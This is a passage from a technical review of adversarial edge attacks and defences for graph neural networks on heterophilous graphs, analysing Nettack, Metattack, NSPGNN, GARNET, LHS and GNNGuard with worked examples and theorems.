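Like the proof, these figures do not account for how a new edge reduces the weight of the existing ones. The published formula scales the size of the effect differently, but the sign is the same. An attacker who could choose any partner would pick a node of degree 1 from another class, because that node's vector is still largely its own features. A real GCN also gives more weight to edges to low-degree nodes, which makes them even better partners for the attacker.

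With only two classes, a same-class attack can do more damage than a cross-class one. If $h=0$ and the target again has ten neighbours, the damage is 0.008 from a cross-class edge to a partner of degree 1, and 0.074 from a same-class edge to a partner of degree 20. An edge to an isolated node of the other class would do more damage than either, 0.099, if the graph contains one. Premise 1 could therefore fail badly on a graph where, for example, bots link almost exclusively to humans. None of the five graphs that Zhu and colleagues tested is of this kind. FB100 has two classes, but its $h$ of 0.531 is above 1/2, so it falls under Theorem 1.

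Snap Patents falls under Theorem 2, but the reversal should be rare there. If the target and its partner have the same degree $d$, the condition simplifies to $d(1-hC)>2(C-1)$. With five classes and $h=0.134$, both nodes need at least 25 neighbours to meet it, while the average node in the sample has about five.

The theorems also have a gap at $h=(d-C+1)/(dC)$, which is 0.12 in the five-class example. At that value, a node and its neighbours together contain equal numbers of each class, so the averages are the same for every class and no choice of weights can separate the nodes.

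### Nettack with one change per target

To check the theorems on real graphs, Zhu and colleagues drew three sets of 60 random targets from each graph and let Nettack change one edge per target. They then looked at the effective attacks on targets that the surrogate GCN had classified correctly. The last two columns give the share of these attacks that lowered homophily, measured first by the nodes' true classes and then by the classes the GCN had predicted on the clean graph.

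| Dataset | Effective attacks | Additions | Lowered homophily, true classes | Lowered homophily, predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

On the citation networks, every effective attack added an edge between nodes of different classes, except for one that deleted a same-class edge on Cora. On FB100, half of the added edges joined nodes of the same true class, and on Snap Patents about a third did (18 of 51).

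The two columns differ because Nettack has no access to the true classes of most nodes, so its attack depends on how the surrogate treats the partner. The GCN had misclassified every partner that shared the target's true class. Such errors are common on both graphs, since an undefended GCN correctly classifies only about 54% of test nodes on FB100 and 27% on Snap Patents. Theorem 2 assumes a correctly classified partner, so these same-class cases are not counterexamples to it.

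Premise 1 still fails for a defender. A filter that used the true classes to delete every cross-class edge would miss half of the adversarial edges on FB100. If it used the GCN's predictions instead, it would catch them all, but it would also delete genuine edges based on predictions that are often wrong.

The experiment does not test the reversal in Theorem 2. Almost all the partners Nettack chose on FB100 and Snap Patents had degree 1 or 2, and none had degree above 5. At such low degrees, the theorem predicts damage only from cross-class edges, even under strong heterophily. Nettack had more damaging options than a high-degree node of the same class, as the table of losses above would suggest.

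### The role of node degree

The preference for low-degree partners depends on the model under attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, studied GNNs for heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of node, such as authors and papers, but need not be heterophilous. They found that linking the target to a hub, a node with very many neighbours, easily fooled these models. Other attackers use more than degree. For example, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, base an attack on graph orbits, the positions that nodes occupy in small patterns of edges.

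If an edge's effect depends on degree as well as class, attacks should work differently on graphs with very uneven degrees. *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) offers indirect evidence from simulated graphs with 1,200 nodes, two equal classes and about ten neighbours per node. In two of the four graph types, most nodes have similar degrees. In the other two, a few hubs have very many neighbours. Miller et al. used Nettack to poison each graph by changing edges around a target node's neighbours, but not the target's own edges, and counted the changes needed before a GCN misclassified the target.

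They mainly studied whether a defender can make attacks harder by choosing which nodes to label for training. One method labels the highest-degree nodes, and the other tries to give every unlabelled node some labelled neighbours. When homophily was high and nodes had no attributes, both methods helped on all four graph types. When homophily was low and attributes were highly informative, they still helped on graphs with even degrees but were slightly harmful on graphs with hubs. Miller and colleagues suggest that low-degree nodes, which mostly attach to hubs, become hard to classify from their neighbours when homophily is low. Clean accuracy also differed most between the ways of choosing training nodes when homophily was low and degrees were uneven.

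This fits the view that degree matters more as homophily falls, but it is weak evidence about premise 1. The study does not record which classes the attacker's edges joined. Its "low homophily" is also relative to the strongly homophilous labelling the researchers start from. They swap labels until the surplus of same-class over cross-class edges has shrunk, for example by half. If 90% of edges were same-class at first, halving the surplus would leave 70%. With two classes, such a graph remains homophilous, and Theorem 1 would apply to direct attacks on it.

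### Why homophily rises on attacked Squirrel

Zhu and Ai (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, report a result that seems to contradict premise 1. They poisoned Squirrel, a network of linked Wikipedia articles, with Metattack and MinMax, at budgets from 1% to 25% of the edges. Accuracy fell, but the homophily ratio rose. They contrast this with homophilous graphs, where attacks lower the ratio. They argue that attackers join nodes whose neighbourhoods have dissimilar features, yet they also describe the harmful edges on heterophilous graphs as connecting nodes of different classes.

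An attack can mostly connect nodes of different classes and still raise the homophily ratio $h$. Adding edges raises $h$ whenever the share of same-class edges among them is greater than $h$ itself. That share would have to exceed 80% on Cora, but only about 22% on Squirrel and 13% on Snap Patents. In the Nettack experiment on Snap Patents, 35% of the effective edges joined nodes of the same class, so they raised $h$ very slightly. An attack that added 20% more edges in the same proportions would raise $h$ from 0.134 to about 0.17, although nearly two thirds of the new edges would connect different classes. The same mixture on Cora would lower $h$ from 0.804 to about 0.73.

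The rise on Squirrel could therefore still come from an attack that mostly adds cross-class edges. It does imply that either same-class edges made up a larger share of the added edges than of the original graph's edges, or the attacker deleted a disproportionate number of cross-class edges. Zhu and Ai plot the ratio without breaking down the changes, so the reason can only be inferred.

The reversal in Theorem 2 might explain this locally, since the average Squirrel node has roughly 80 neighbours, but not for the graph as a whole. Squirrel's $h$ of about 0.22 is just above 1/5, so Theorem 1 applies there and predicts a fall. Between two nodes with 80 neighbours each, the reversal requires $h$ below 0.18, and some neighbourhoods may well be below that. Theorem 2 assumes that all neighbourhoods have the same $h$, so applying it locally is only suggestive.

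Errors in the surrogate's predictions probably contribute too. Poisoning attacks of this kind commonly use predicted classes for unlabelled nodes, and even on the clean graph the nine models in Zhu and Ai's comparison classify only 34% to 62% of Squirrel's test nodes correctly. An edge meant to cross classes will therefore often join two nodes of the same class. These errors may not explain the rise in homophily on their own, however. If the partners' true classes were random and the five classes equally large, 20% of the new edges would join nodes of the same class, just below the share needed for homophily to rise. On Snap Patents the share was well above 20%, but that figure comes from only 51 attacks.

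The theorems concern evasion, while Zhu and Ai used poisoning. A poisoner could do damage by adding same-class edges around the training nodes, so that the model learns a pattern the test nodes don't follow. In *Refining Latent Homophilic Structures over Heterophilic Graphs for Robust Graph Convolution Networks*, Qiu, Nan and colleagues trace the main weakness of GCNs on heterophilous graphs to this sort of structural mismatch between training and test data.

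The number of changes also matters. With a single change, Nettack can always use a partner of degree 1 or 2. A 25% budget on Squirrel is about 54,000 edges, or about 21 new ones per node, and an attacker who adds that many cannot keep finding low-degree partners. Each addition also raises the degrees of both nodes, so later changes involve degrees closer to the range where same-class edges can do damage.

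Attacks can also raise homophily on datasets other than Squirrel. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports that larger injection attacks raised measured homophily for most of the models tested on a dataset of news stories shared by social media users. That experiment classified whole graphs rather than nodes, and the attacker injected nodes representing real users from other graphs without optimising their features.

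No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations for Squirrel. Doing so would require counting added and deleted edges by the true and predicted classes of their endpoints, under both evasion and poisoning, as the budget grows from one change to many.

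## Can node features reveal which edges are adversarial?

Premise 2 is that nodes of different classes have different features. A defence needs more than this on a heterophilous graph, where many genuine edges also connect dissimilar nodes. The features would have to distinguish the adversarial edges from these genuine ones.

Zhu and Ai tested whether node features reveal adversarial edges on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles. They attacked the graph with Metattack and MinMax, then measured the cosine similarity between the two ends of each adversarial and genuine edge. When they used the nodes' own features, the two distributions were about the same, so no threshold could remove the adversarial edges and spare the genuine ones. GNNGuard computes the same similarity in its first layer, and GCN-Jaccard computes a closely related one.

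Zhu and Ai then replaced each node's own features with sums over its neighbourhood. In the product $AX$ of the adjacency and feature matrices, row $u$ is the sum of the features of $u$'s neighbours. In $A^\tau X$, it is the sum of the features at the ends of all $\tau$-step walks from $u$. At one and two steps, the cosine similarity between the rows of an edge's two endpoints was much lower on average for adversarial edges than for genuine ones. At five and ten steps, the two distributions merged again. They show these results as density plots and give no detection rates, so it is unclear how many genuine edges a defender would lose by filtering on $AX$.

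### Why the neighbours' features are more telling

A small example shows how the sums can help. Article $u$ contains only the word "reptile" and links to article $v$, which contains only "habitat". Articles $u$ and $v$ also link to the same two other articles, one containing both words and one containing only "reptile". An attacker links $u$ to $w$, an article containing only "actor". Of the three genuine neighbours of $w$, one contains only "studio", one contains only "actor", and one contains both.

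| Article | Own words | Sum over neighbours after the attack (reptile, habitat, actor, studio) |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | reptile | (2, 2, 1, 0) |
| $v$ | habitat | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| $w$ | actor | (1, 0, 2, 2) |

The genuine edge $u$–$v$ and the adversarial edge $u$–$w$ both have a similarity of 0 when we compare the nodes' own features. When we compare their neighbours' features instead, the genuine edge scores 0.84 and the adversarial one 0.44. Individual articles have few words in common even when they cover the same subject, but their neighbours add more of the relevant vocabulary, and linked articles often share some neighbours.

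Something like this probably explains the result on Chameleon, where the average node has roughly 30 neighbours. Chameleon's classes are levels of traffic, not subjects, so the sums may detect edges between distant parts of Wikipedia, whether or not those edges join different classes.

The explanation depends on linked nodes having similar surroundings, which not every heterophilous graph satisfies. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, every genuine edge joins an A to a B, and features encode the class. Every genuine edge then has a similarity of 0 under $AX$, because an A's neighbours are all Bs and a B's neighbours are all As, while an adversarial edge between two As scores close to 1. Using $A^2X$ does not help, because two steps lead back to the node's own class. A filter based on either measure would delete the genuine edges and keep the adversarial one. Experiments on Chameleon cannot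 show this problem, because the graph is close to randomly wired.

Zhu and Ai attribute the failure at five and ten steps to over-smoothing, the tendency of repeated aggregation to make all nodes alike. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors $v_k$ of $A$ show how this comes about:

$$A^\tau X=\sum_k \lambda_k^\tau\, v_k v_k^\top X .$$

Each extra step multiplies every term by its eigenvalue, so the term with the largest eigenvalue gradually drowns out the rest. If the next largest is 0.6 times as big, its relative weight is 0.36 after two steps, 0.08 after five and 0.006 after ten. What remains is $v_1v_1^\top X$, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so all pairs of nodes end up with a similarity near 1. (This holds for a connected graph unless it is bipartite, like the two-class example.)

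### A theorem about attack loss

Zhu and Ai also offer a theorem to explain why attackers join nodes with dissimilar neighbourhoods. They start from the usual linear surrogate, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^\tau XW)$, with predictions $S$ and true labels $Y$. One gradient step on the weights $W$ changes the surrogate's outputs in proportion to $\hat A^\tau X(\hat A^\tau X)^\top(S-Y)$. They substitute this into the attack loss, which is the negative of the classification loss, and obtain

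$$d\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\propto-\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,\delta_i\cdot\delta_j,\qquad K=A^\tau X(A^\tau X)^\top .$$

$K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the summed feature vectors of nodes $i$ and $j$, and $\delta_i$ is the error in node $i$'s predicted probabilities, divided by the node's degree. Zhu and Ai conclude that the attacker gains the most influence by joining nodes $u$ and $v$ with a low $K_{uv}$.

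The conclusion does not follow from the formula. The derivation keeps the graph fixed and changes the weights, so it describes the effect of a training step, not of adding an edge. The sum also runs over all pairs of nodes, whether or not they are linked.

Another problem is that the terms have different signs. If the model assigns two nodes of class A to their correct class with probability 0.7, then, ignoring degrees, both have the error vector (−0.3, 0.3), and $\delta_i\cdot\delta_j=0.18$. A node of class B that the model predicts equally well has the error vector (0.3, −0.3), and its dot product with either class A vector is −0.18. A low $K_{ij}$ therefore has opposite effects on the sum depending on whether the two nodes share a class.

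The formula does support a weaker argument. Its sum can be read as measuring how much one step of gradient descent lowers the classification loss. Training is fastest when nodes of the same class have similar feature sums and nodes of different classes have dissimilar ones. An attacker could therefore disrupt training by adding an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ of different classes to make them more alike. The edge adds $x_v$ to $u$'s feature sum and $x_u$ to $v$'s, which raises $K_{uv}$ if features are non-negative, as word counts are. Nodes of different classes whose neighbourhoods do not yet resemble each other would then be natural targets.

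This is a good reason to measure similarity on $AX$, but it doesn't prove that adversarial edges will score low, and it assumes that different classes have different neighbourhoods. Zhu and Ai regard the theorem as independent of homophily. Their better evidence for generality is the empirical finding that the same separation appears on Cora, Citeseer and Photo (a network of products from an online shop), but all three graphs are homophilous.

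### NSPGNN: a new graph from similar neighbourhoods

Zhu and Ai built a defence on this measure, the Neighbor Similarity Preserving Graph Neural Network (NSPGNN). It works as follows:

1. Compute $AX$ and $A^2X$ from the received graph, and the cosine similarity of every pair of nodes under each.
2. Link every node to its $k_1$ most similar nodes. This gives two "positive" graphs, one from $AX$ and one from $A^2X$.
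3. Link every node to its $k_2$ least similar nodes, which gives two "negative" graphs.
4. In each layer, blend the two positive graphs into one matrix $\hat A^p$ and the two negative graphs into another, $\hat A^n$, with weights that a small learned function sets for each node.
5. Smooth the nodes' vectors over the positive graph, sharpen them over the negative graph, and add the node's own vector:

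$$H^{(l)}=\sigma\big(H^{(l-1)}W_s+\hat A^pH^{(l-1)}W_o+(I-\hat A^n)H^{(l-1)}W_d\big).$$

The second term is a low-pass filter and the third a high-pass filter. Zhu and Ai choose $k_1$ and $k_2$ between 1 and 30 by accuracy on validation nodes.

The received edges do not appear in the formula. Zhu and Ai sometimes describe NSPGNN as pruning malicious links, but it discards all the links and passes messages over new ones, so an adversarial edge can affect the result only through the sums in step 1. The model therefore applies to more graphs than the edge test behind it. For example, in the graph where every edge joins an A to a B, every A has only Bs as neighbours, so the positive graph correctly links As to As.

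NSPGNN reached 49.98% accuracy on Squirrel after Metattack changed 25% of the edges, against 37.45% for the next best model built for heterophily. On Chameleon, under MinMax at the same budget, it reached 53.05%, against 47.79% for the next best, a defence called GARNET. The table compares the two defences' percentage accuracy before and after each attack. Metattack ran out of memory on Crocodile, a third network of Wikipedia articles, which has an $h$ of 0.23.

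| Graph and attack (25% of edges) | NSPGNN, clean | NSPGNN, attacked | GARNET, clean | GARNET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Metattack | 73.8 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 54.8 |
| Chameleon, MinMax | 73.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 | 47.8 |
| Squirrel, Metattack | 62.2 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 |
| Squirrel, MinMax | 62.2 | 41.5 | 47.8 | 33.2 |
| Crocodile, MinMax | 72.0 | 59.4 | 68.5 | 60.8 |

NSPGNN's lead over GARNET is smaller after the attack in every row, and on Crocodile NSPGNN falls behind, so most of its advantage is already present on the clean graph. NSPGNN compares better with undefended models. GPR-GNN, a heterophily model that learns how much weight to give each distance in the graph, nearly matches NSPGNN on clean Chameleon with 71.0% accuracy, but drops to 38.4% under MinMax.

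The duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel may account for part of the advantage on clean graphs. Two articles with identical links have identical rows in $AX$ and $A^2X$, so their similarity is 1 and each is the other's nearest neighbour. The positive graph can then connect a test node to its duplicate in the training set, which has the same label. Adversarial edges make duplicates less similar, but a node with dozens of genuine links can gain several adversarial ones and still closely match its duplicate.

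Zhu and Ai did not test NSPGNN on versions of these graphs without duplicates. When they removed the negative graphs, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on Squirrel under Metattack and 1.5 on Chameleon under MinMax. Most of NSPGNN's accuracy evidently comes from the positive graphs, which would be expected if duplicates mattered, but also if neighbourhoods were informative without them.

NSPGNN computes its sums from a graph that may already contain adversarial edges, so an informed attacker could manipulate them. In the example with the articles, suppose the attacker adds a second edge, from $u$ to the article containing "actor" and "studio". The sum for $u$ becomes (2, 2, 2, 1). Its similarity to $w$ rises from 0.44 to 0.74, while its similarity to the genuine neighbour $v$ falls from 0.84 to 0.70, so two added edges are enough to make $u$ more similar to $w$ than to $v$.

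An attacker could apply the same idea to NSPGNN by copying part of the neighbourhood of a node from another class. This would take few edge changes for a target with three neighbours and many for one with eighty. Zhu and Ai did not test an adaptive attack. They used the standard versions of Metattack and MinMax, which do not take the nearest-neighbour lists into account. Their results show that NSPGNN withstands attacks designed for other models, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found this kind of evidence unreliable for earlier defences.

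### GARNET: a new graph from the spectrum

GARNET, which Deng and colleagues published in 2022, also replaces the input graph. Zhu and Ai describe it as a defence that does not depend on homophily. It first calculates a spectral embedding, which gives each node a short list of coordinates from the graph's leading spectral components, weighted by importance. It then builds a base graph from these coordinates and uses a probabilistic graphical model to prune edges that contribute little.

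The leading components capture patterns that many edges share, such as a dense group of nodes or two groups that link mainly to each other. A few scattered adversarial edges have little effect on these patterns, so dropping the weaker components should remove much of the damage. This reasoning doesn't require neighbours to be alike, because a heterophilous pattern can be as regular as a homophilous one.

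GARNET's results on heterophilous graphs depend on the attack. Under MinMax with a 25% budget, it beat all six heterophily models in Zhu and Ai's comparison on all three Wikipedia networks, by 5.4 points on Crocodile, 4.0 on Chameleon and 0.5 on Squirrel. Its accuracy on Crocodile hardly changed with the budget, at 59.5% for 10% and 60.8% for 25%. Under Metattack it had almost no advantage. On Chameleon it scored 54.8%, while BM-GCN, a heterophily model that learns separate aggregation rules for different classes of neighbour, scored 54.7% with no defence.

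A reduced-rank graph also loses genuine detail. GARNET scores 47.8% on clean Squirrel, below four of the six heterophily models, the best of which scores 53.7%. Zhu and Ai attribute this to the graphical model, whose strong assumption that node values are jointly Gaussian lowers, in their view, the quality of the base graph. They offer no experiment that isolates the assumption's effect, and the loss could equally come from discarding components. An attacker with a large budget could also try to create a pattern strong enough to enter the leading components, which neither MinMax nor Metattack attempts.

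### LHS: a new graph from own features and labels

Qiu and colleagues' method, LHS, starts from nodes' own features and learns a "latent homophilic structure", a graph in which neighbours mostly share a class even though neighbours in the original do not. They found that comparing own features pair by pair is a poor way to build such a graph. When they linked nodes by cosine similarity, average similarities were only 0.06 to 0.35. On Squirrel, Chameleon and even Cora, nodes were on average more similar to their neighbours of other classes than to those of their own. The Cora result is surprising because GCN-Jaccard works well there. However, GCN-Jaccard only needs to recognise pairs with nothing in common, whereas building a graph this way requires similarity to pick out the right partners among pairs that are already alike.

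LHS instead tries to write each node's features as a weighted sum of all the other nodes' features:

$$\min_Q\ \lVert X-QX\rVert_F^2+\lambda_1\lVert Q\rVert_F^2\quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{diag}(Q)=0 .$$

The condition on the diagonal prevents a node from reconstructing itself. If $q_{ij}$ is large, node $j$ is useful for reconstructing node $i$, and the hope is that the two nodes share a class. LHS makes $Q$ symmetric, removes noise with a low-rank approximation (of rank 21 for five classes), and turns the result into edge weights between 0 and 1. A GCN then runs on the edges whose weights exceed a threshold.

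The next stage refines these weights. LHS makes two randomly damaged copies of the new graph and trains the GCN to give each node similar vectors in both. It also uses the training labels, drawing labelled nodes of the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart. The resulting vectors take the place of $X$, and the whole procedure runs a second time. At the end of each round, LHS mixes in some of the received graph,

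$$S^*\leftarrow\zeta A+(1-\zeta)S^*,$$

with a smaller $\zeta$ for more heterophilous graphs. An attack on edges has little influence when $\zeta$ is small. For one Squirrel node that Qiu and colleagues show as an example, the share of neighbours in its own class rose from 25% to 55%.

In their poisoning tests on Squirrel, Chameleon and Actor (a network of actors who appear on the same web pages), LHS was the most accurate method at every budget up to 25%, beating Pro-GNN by as much as 20 points. They also tried an evasion attack that follows a fixed rule, joining nodes of different classes with probability 0.9. This attack reduced LHS's accuracy from 72.3% to 60.1% on Chameleon and from 86.3% to 68.2% on Texas, but LHS still beat the five other methods.

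On Squirrel, both LHS and BM-GCN scored higher under the attack than on the clean graph (62.1% against 60.3% for LHS, and 59.8% against 51.4% for BM-GCN). The rule may make classes easier to recognise, because if the nodes of a class link to nearly everything except one another, their links reveal their class. The clean and attacked figures may also come from different set-ups. Either way, the Squirrel results do not measure how well LHS resists damage.

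Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Zhu and Ai include an MLP baseline, which would have been useful because a method that rebuilds the graph from the nodes' own features could be robust because of those features alone. On Texas, an MLP reached 92% in the 2021 experiments mentioned earlier, far above the 68.2% that LHS achieved under attack, though the two papers may have split the data differently.

Like NSPGNN, LHS has not been tested against an adaptive attack. It also scales poorly, since $Q$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, which means 27 million entries for Squirrel and 389 million for Pubmed. The case for LHS rests partly on the observation that attacked nodes in Squirrel are more heterophilous than training nodes. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in homophily that Zhu and Ai measured on the same dataset.

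### How far better features help

Many of the datasets discussed so far describe a node by the words it contains. This is a crude guide to meaning, since "car" and "automobile" count as entirely different. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how defences perform with features from modern text encoders. They used ten graphs whose nodes carry text, including citation, social and product networks. Their encoders included word counts and two language models, MiniLM and RoBERTa, which turn a text into a vector that reflects its meaning.

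Under an evasion attack on 20% of the edges, GNNGuard ranked low among the defences with word counts as node features, but near the top with features from RoBERTa. Larger language models did not always give better results. On Cora, GNNGuard again ranked low with features from Mistral-7B, a much larger model than RoBERTa.

Lei and colleagues also measured how well each encoder separates same-class from cross-class edges. On a version of the Photo product network that includes text, RoBERTa did best, but a threshold that removed 80% of cross-class edges kept only 40% of same-class edges. Deleting 80% of all edges at random would have kept 20% of same-class edges, so the features are informative, but the filter loses more than half of the edges it is meant to protect. On Pubmed, whose classes are close in meaning, similarities clustered around 0.6 for both kinds of edge.

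To limit this loss, Lei and colleagues propose Guardual, a version of GNNGuard that filters less during training than during testing. If $p$ is the share of same-class edges that a threshold keeps and $f$ the share of cross-class edges that it removes, Guardual trains with the threshold that maximises $0.7p+0.3f$ and tests with the one that maximises $0.5p+0.5f$. On four of the ten graphs, including Photo, the best training threshold was 0, which removes almost nothing. The Photo figures above give a training score of $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.8=0.52$, while keeping every edge gives 0.7. Guardual was the strongest GNN defence against structural evasion in their tests, but choosing its thresholds requires knowing which edges cross classes. That is easier in this experiment than in most, because 60% of the nodes have training labels.

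Better features also help models that have no defence. Lei and colleagues tested an injection attack that generates text for its new nodes and targets word-count features. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora when the number of injected edges is about 20% of the number of original edges.

| Model | Word counts | MiniLM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.3 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| GNNGuard | 67.6 | 82.9 | 83.2 |

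GNNGuard's eight-point advantage disappears once both models use a language model, because the attack then barely works. But on Pubmed, GNNGuard kept a lead of about six points with RoBERTa. Part of the apparent protection from language-model features comes from a mismatch between the attacker's features and the defender's. The main structural attacks also use word counts against models that use RoBERTa. In a separate test on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science, a GCN with RoBERTa features had 31.5% accuracy when the attacker used word counts and 20.9% when the attacker used RoBERTa too.

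Relying on features is a weakness if an attacker can edit them. When a word-swapping attack changed the text of nodes in Cora, GNNGuard with RoBERTa features scored 71.4%, while a plain GCN scored 87.4%. A node with altered text may no longer resemble its genuine neighbours, and a similarity-based defence then cuts it off from them, losing the information that could correct the error.

None of the ten graphs is a standard heterophilous benchmark, so these experiments do not show how much better features would help on one. There is reason to expect less benefit, because genuine cross-class edges also join nodes of different classes. A good encoder makes class differences easier to detect, which strengthens premise 2 as stated, but it does so for genuine and adversarial edges alike. If a filter had the same success rates on Snap Patents as RoBERTa has on Photo, it would delete about 77% of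 the genuine edges. A similarity test would work on such a graph only if adversarial edges differed from genuine ones in some way other than joining unlike nodes.

### When linked nodes are less alike than unlinked ones

Under strong heterophily, similarity can be misleading, because linked nodes can be less similar than unlinked ones. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, studied a privacy attack in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a secret graph from information about its nodes. They scored every pair of nodes by similarity and used the AUC to measure how well the score predicts which pairs have an edge. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair is more similar than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that linked pairs tend to be less similar than unlinked ones. The table gives results for a two-layer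 GCN. Cornell and Wisconsin, like Texas, are networks of university web pages.

| Similarity of | Cora | Texas | Cornell | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own features | 0.781 | 0.561 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| Hidden layers | 0.766 | 0.353 | 0.346 | 0.574 |
| Predictions | 0.712 | 0.270 | 0.316 | 0.572 |
| True labels | 0.815 | 0.347 | 0.422 | 0.424 |

On Cora, linked nodes tend to be more similar than unlinked ones by every kind of similarity. On Texas, the similarity of nodes' own features predicts edges only slightly better than chance, and when similarity is measured on the GCN's predictions, an unlinked pair is more similar than a linked pair 73% of the time. Combining signals can reduce performance further. On Texas, averaging the similarity of own features with that of true labels lowers the AUC from 0.561 to 0.414.

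Zhou and colleagues compared genuine edges with unlinked pairs of nodes, not with adversarial edges. Their result still matters for defences because an attacker who adds edges must choose from those unlinked pairs. If the choice were random, a defence that favoured edges between nodes with similar predictions would rank adversarial edges above genuine ones on Texas. Real attackers do not choose at random, and Texas has only 183 nodes, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The risk is greatest for defences such as GNNGuard that compare hidden vectors after the first layer.

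If a score is reliably wrong, a defender could in principle reverse it and trust the dissimilar pairs. Most edges in an attacked graph are still genuine, so the defender should be able to tell from the received graph which direction applies. But the direction also depends on the model. When GPR-GNN replaces the GCN, hidden-layer similarity on Texas has an AUC of 0.757.

A reversed score would still place each edge on a single scale from similar to dissimilar. Zhou and colleagues analyse this kind of simplification in a model where the probability of an edge between nodes of classes $a$ and $b$ is $B_{ab}$. They prove that knowing only whether two nodes share a class is less informative about edges than knowing both classes, unless all same-class pairs have one edge probability and all cross-class pairs have another. Real graphs are seldom so uniform. On a university website, student pages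 might often link to course pages but rarely to project pages. An adversarial link from a student page to a project page would then be suspicious, even though both kinds of link cross classes.

To use such patterns, a defender would have to estimate which pairs of classes normally link, and would need the classes of unlabelled nodes to do so. An undefended GCN classifies only about 27% of test nodes correctly on Snap Patents, so its predictions there would be a poor basis for that estimate.

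## What is lost when edges between unlike nodes are removed

Premise 3 is that genuine edges between dissimilar nodes are few or uninformative, so a defence can delete them and lose little. A heterophilous graph has many such edges, so the premise depends on how much information they give a classifier. Undefended models on clean graphs provide the best measure of this, because neither an attack nor a defence affects their accuracy.

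### A graph in which every edge crosses classes

Suppose a graph has two classes of equal size, and each node has a single feature. The feature is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The sign of a node's own feature then gives the right class only about 69% of the time.

If every node now has 16 neighbours, all from the other class, averaging their values divides the noise by 4. The average for a class A node's neighbours is then centred on −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a classifier that predicts A when the average is negative is right about 98% of the time.

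A defence that identified every cross-class edge would delete the whole graph and return accuracy to 69%. A defence that uses only features might delete each edge whose endpoints have features of opposite sign. That removes about 57% of the edges and leaves each node only with neighbours of its own sign. The size of the neighbours' average still carries some information, but its sign only repeats the node's own. A classifier that still reversed the sign of this average would be right about 31% of the time.

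If a share $h$ of a class A node's neighbours belong to class A, their expected average is

$$h\cdot(+1)+(1-h)\cdot(-1)=2h-1,$$

and for class B it is the same number with the opposite sign. The neighbours' signal therefore has strength $|2h-1|$. The table gives the accuracy from 16 neighbours alone, with the sign reversed when $h$ is below 0.5.

| h | Signal strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 98% |
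| 0.125 or 0.875 | 0.75 | 93% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.375 or 0.625 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

The worst case is a graph whose edges show no preference for like or unlike nodes, and a fully heterophilous graph is as good as a fully homophilous one. Luan, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?*, derived the same factor and called the dip in the middle the "mid-homophily pitfall". In their two-class simulations, averaging worked best at both extremes of $h$, a high-pass filter at low to medium values, and the node's own features at medium to high values. Deleting every edge would have been the best choice only in that last range.

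Strong heterophily is less useful with more than two classes. If there are $C$ classes and the cross-class edges spread evenly over them, the factor becomes $(Ch-1)/(C-1)$, which is zero at $h=1/C$ and only $-1/(C-1)$ at $h=0$. With five classes, a node in a fully heterophilous graph would need 16 times as many neighbours as one in a fully homophilous graph to get the same accuracy. The exception is when cross-class edges follow a pattern. If class A always links to B, B to C and so on, a neighbour's class again determines the node's own.

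### The condition that neighbourhoods be distinctive

Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, turned this idea into a general claim: a GCN can do well at any level of homophily if nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhoods and different classes have different ones. Their first theorem makes four assumptions:

1. A node's features come from a distribution that depends only on its class.
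2. The individual features are independent of one another.
3. No feature is larger than some bound $B$.
4. The classes of a node's neighbours are independent draws from a distribution that depends only on the node's class.

The theorem concerns one GCN layer without its non-linearity. Under these assumptions, all nodes of a class have the same expected output, and the actual output $h_i$ of node $i$ is unlikely to be far from it:

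$$\Pr\big(\lVert h_i-\mathbb E[h_i]\rVert_2\ge t\big)\le 2\ell\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2\ell}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the node's degree, $\ell$ the number of features and $\rho$ the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The bound shrinks as the degree grows, so high-degree nodes lie close to their class's centre.

A second theorem compares how well a node's class can be predicted from its own features and from the average of its neighbours' features in a two-class random graph. The neighbours' average is the better predictor when the node's degree exceeds $1/(2h-1)^2$. At $h=0.1$ or $0.9$ this threshold is 1.56 (the paper prints 1.23), so two neighbours are enough, but at $h=0.45$ a node needs more than a hundred. The theorem assumes that only one of the two is used, and a model that used both could gain from fewer neighbours.

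To test the claim on more classes, Ma and colleagues arranged Cora's seven classes in a ring and added edges only between classes next to each other in the ring. As $h$ fell from 0.81, a GCN's accuracy first dropped and then recovered. It reached 86% at $h=0.25$, higher than on the original graph, and approached 100% as they added more edges. They then made some of the new edges random. At the same $h$ of 0.25, accuracy fell as the random share rose, and when all the new edges were random, accuracy never recovered. Ma and colleagues therefore distinguish "good" from "bad" heterophily.

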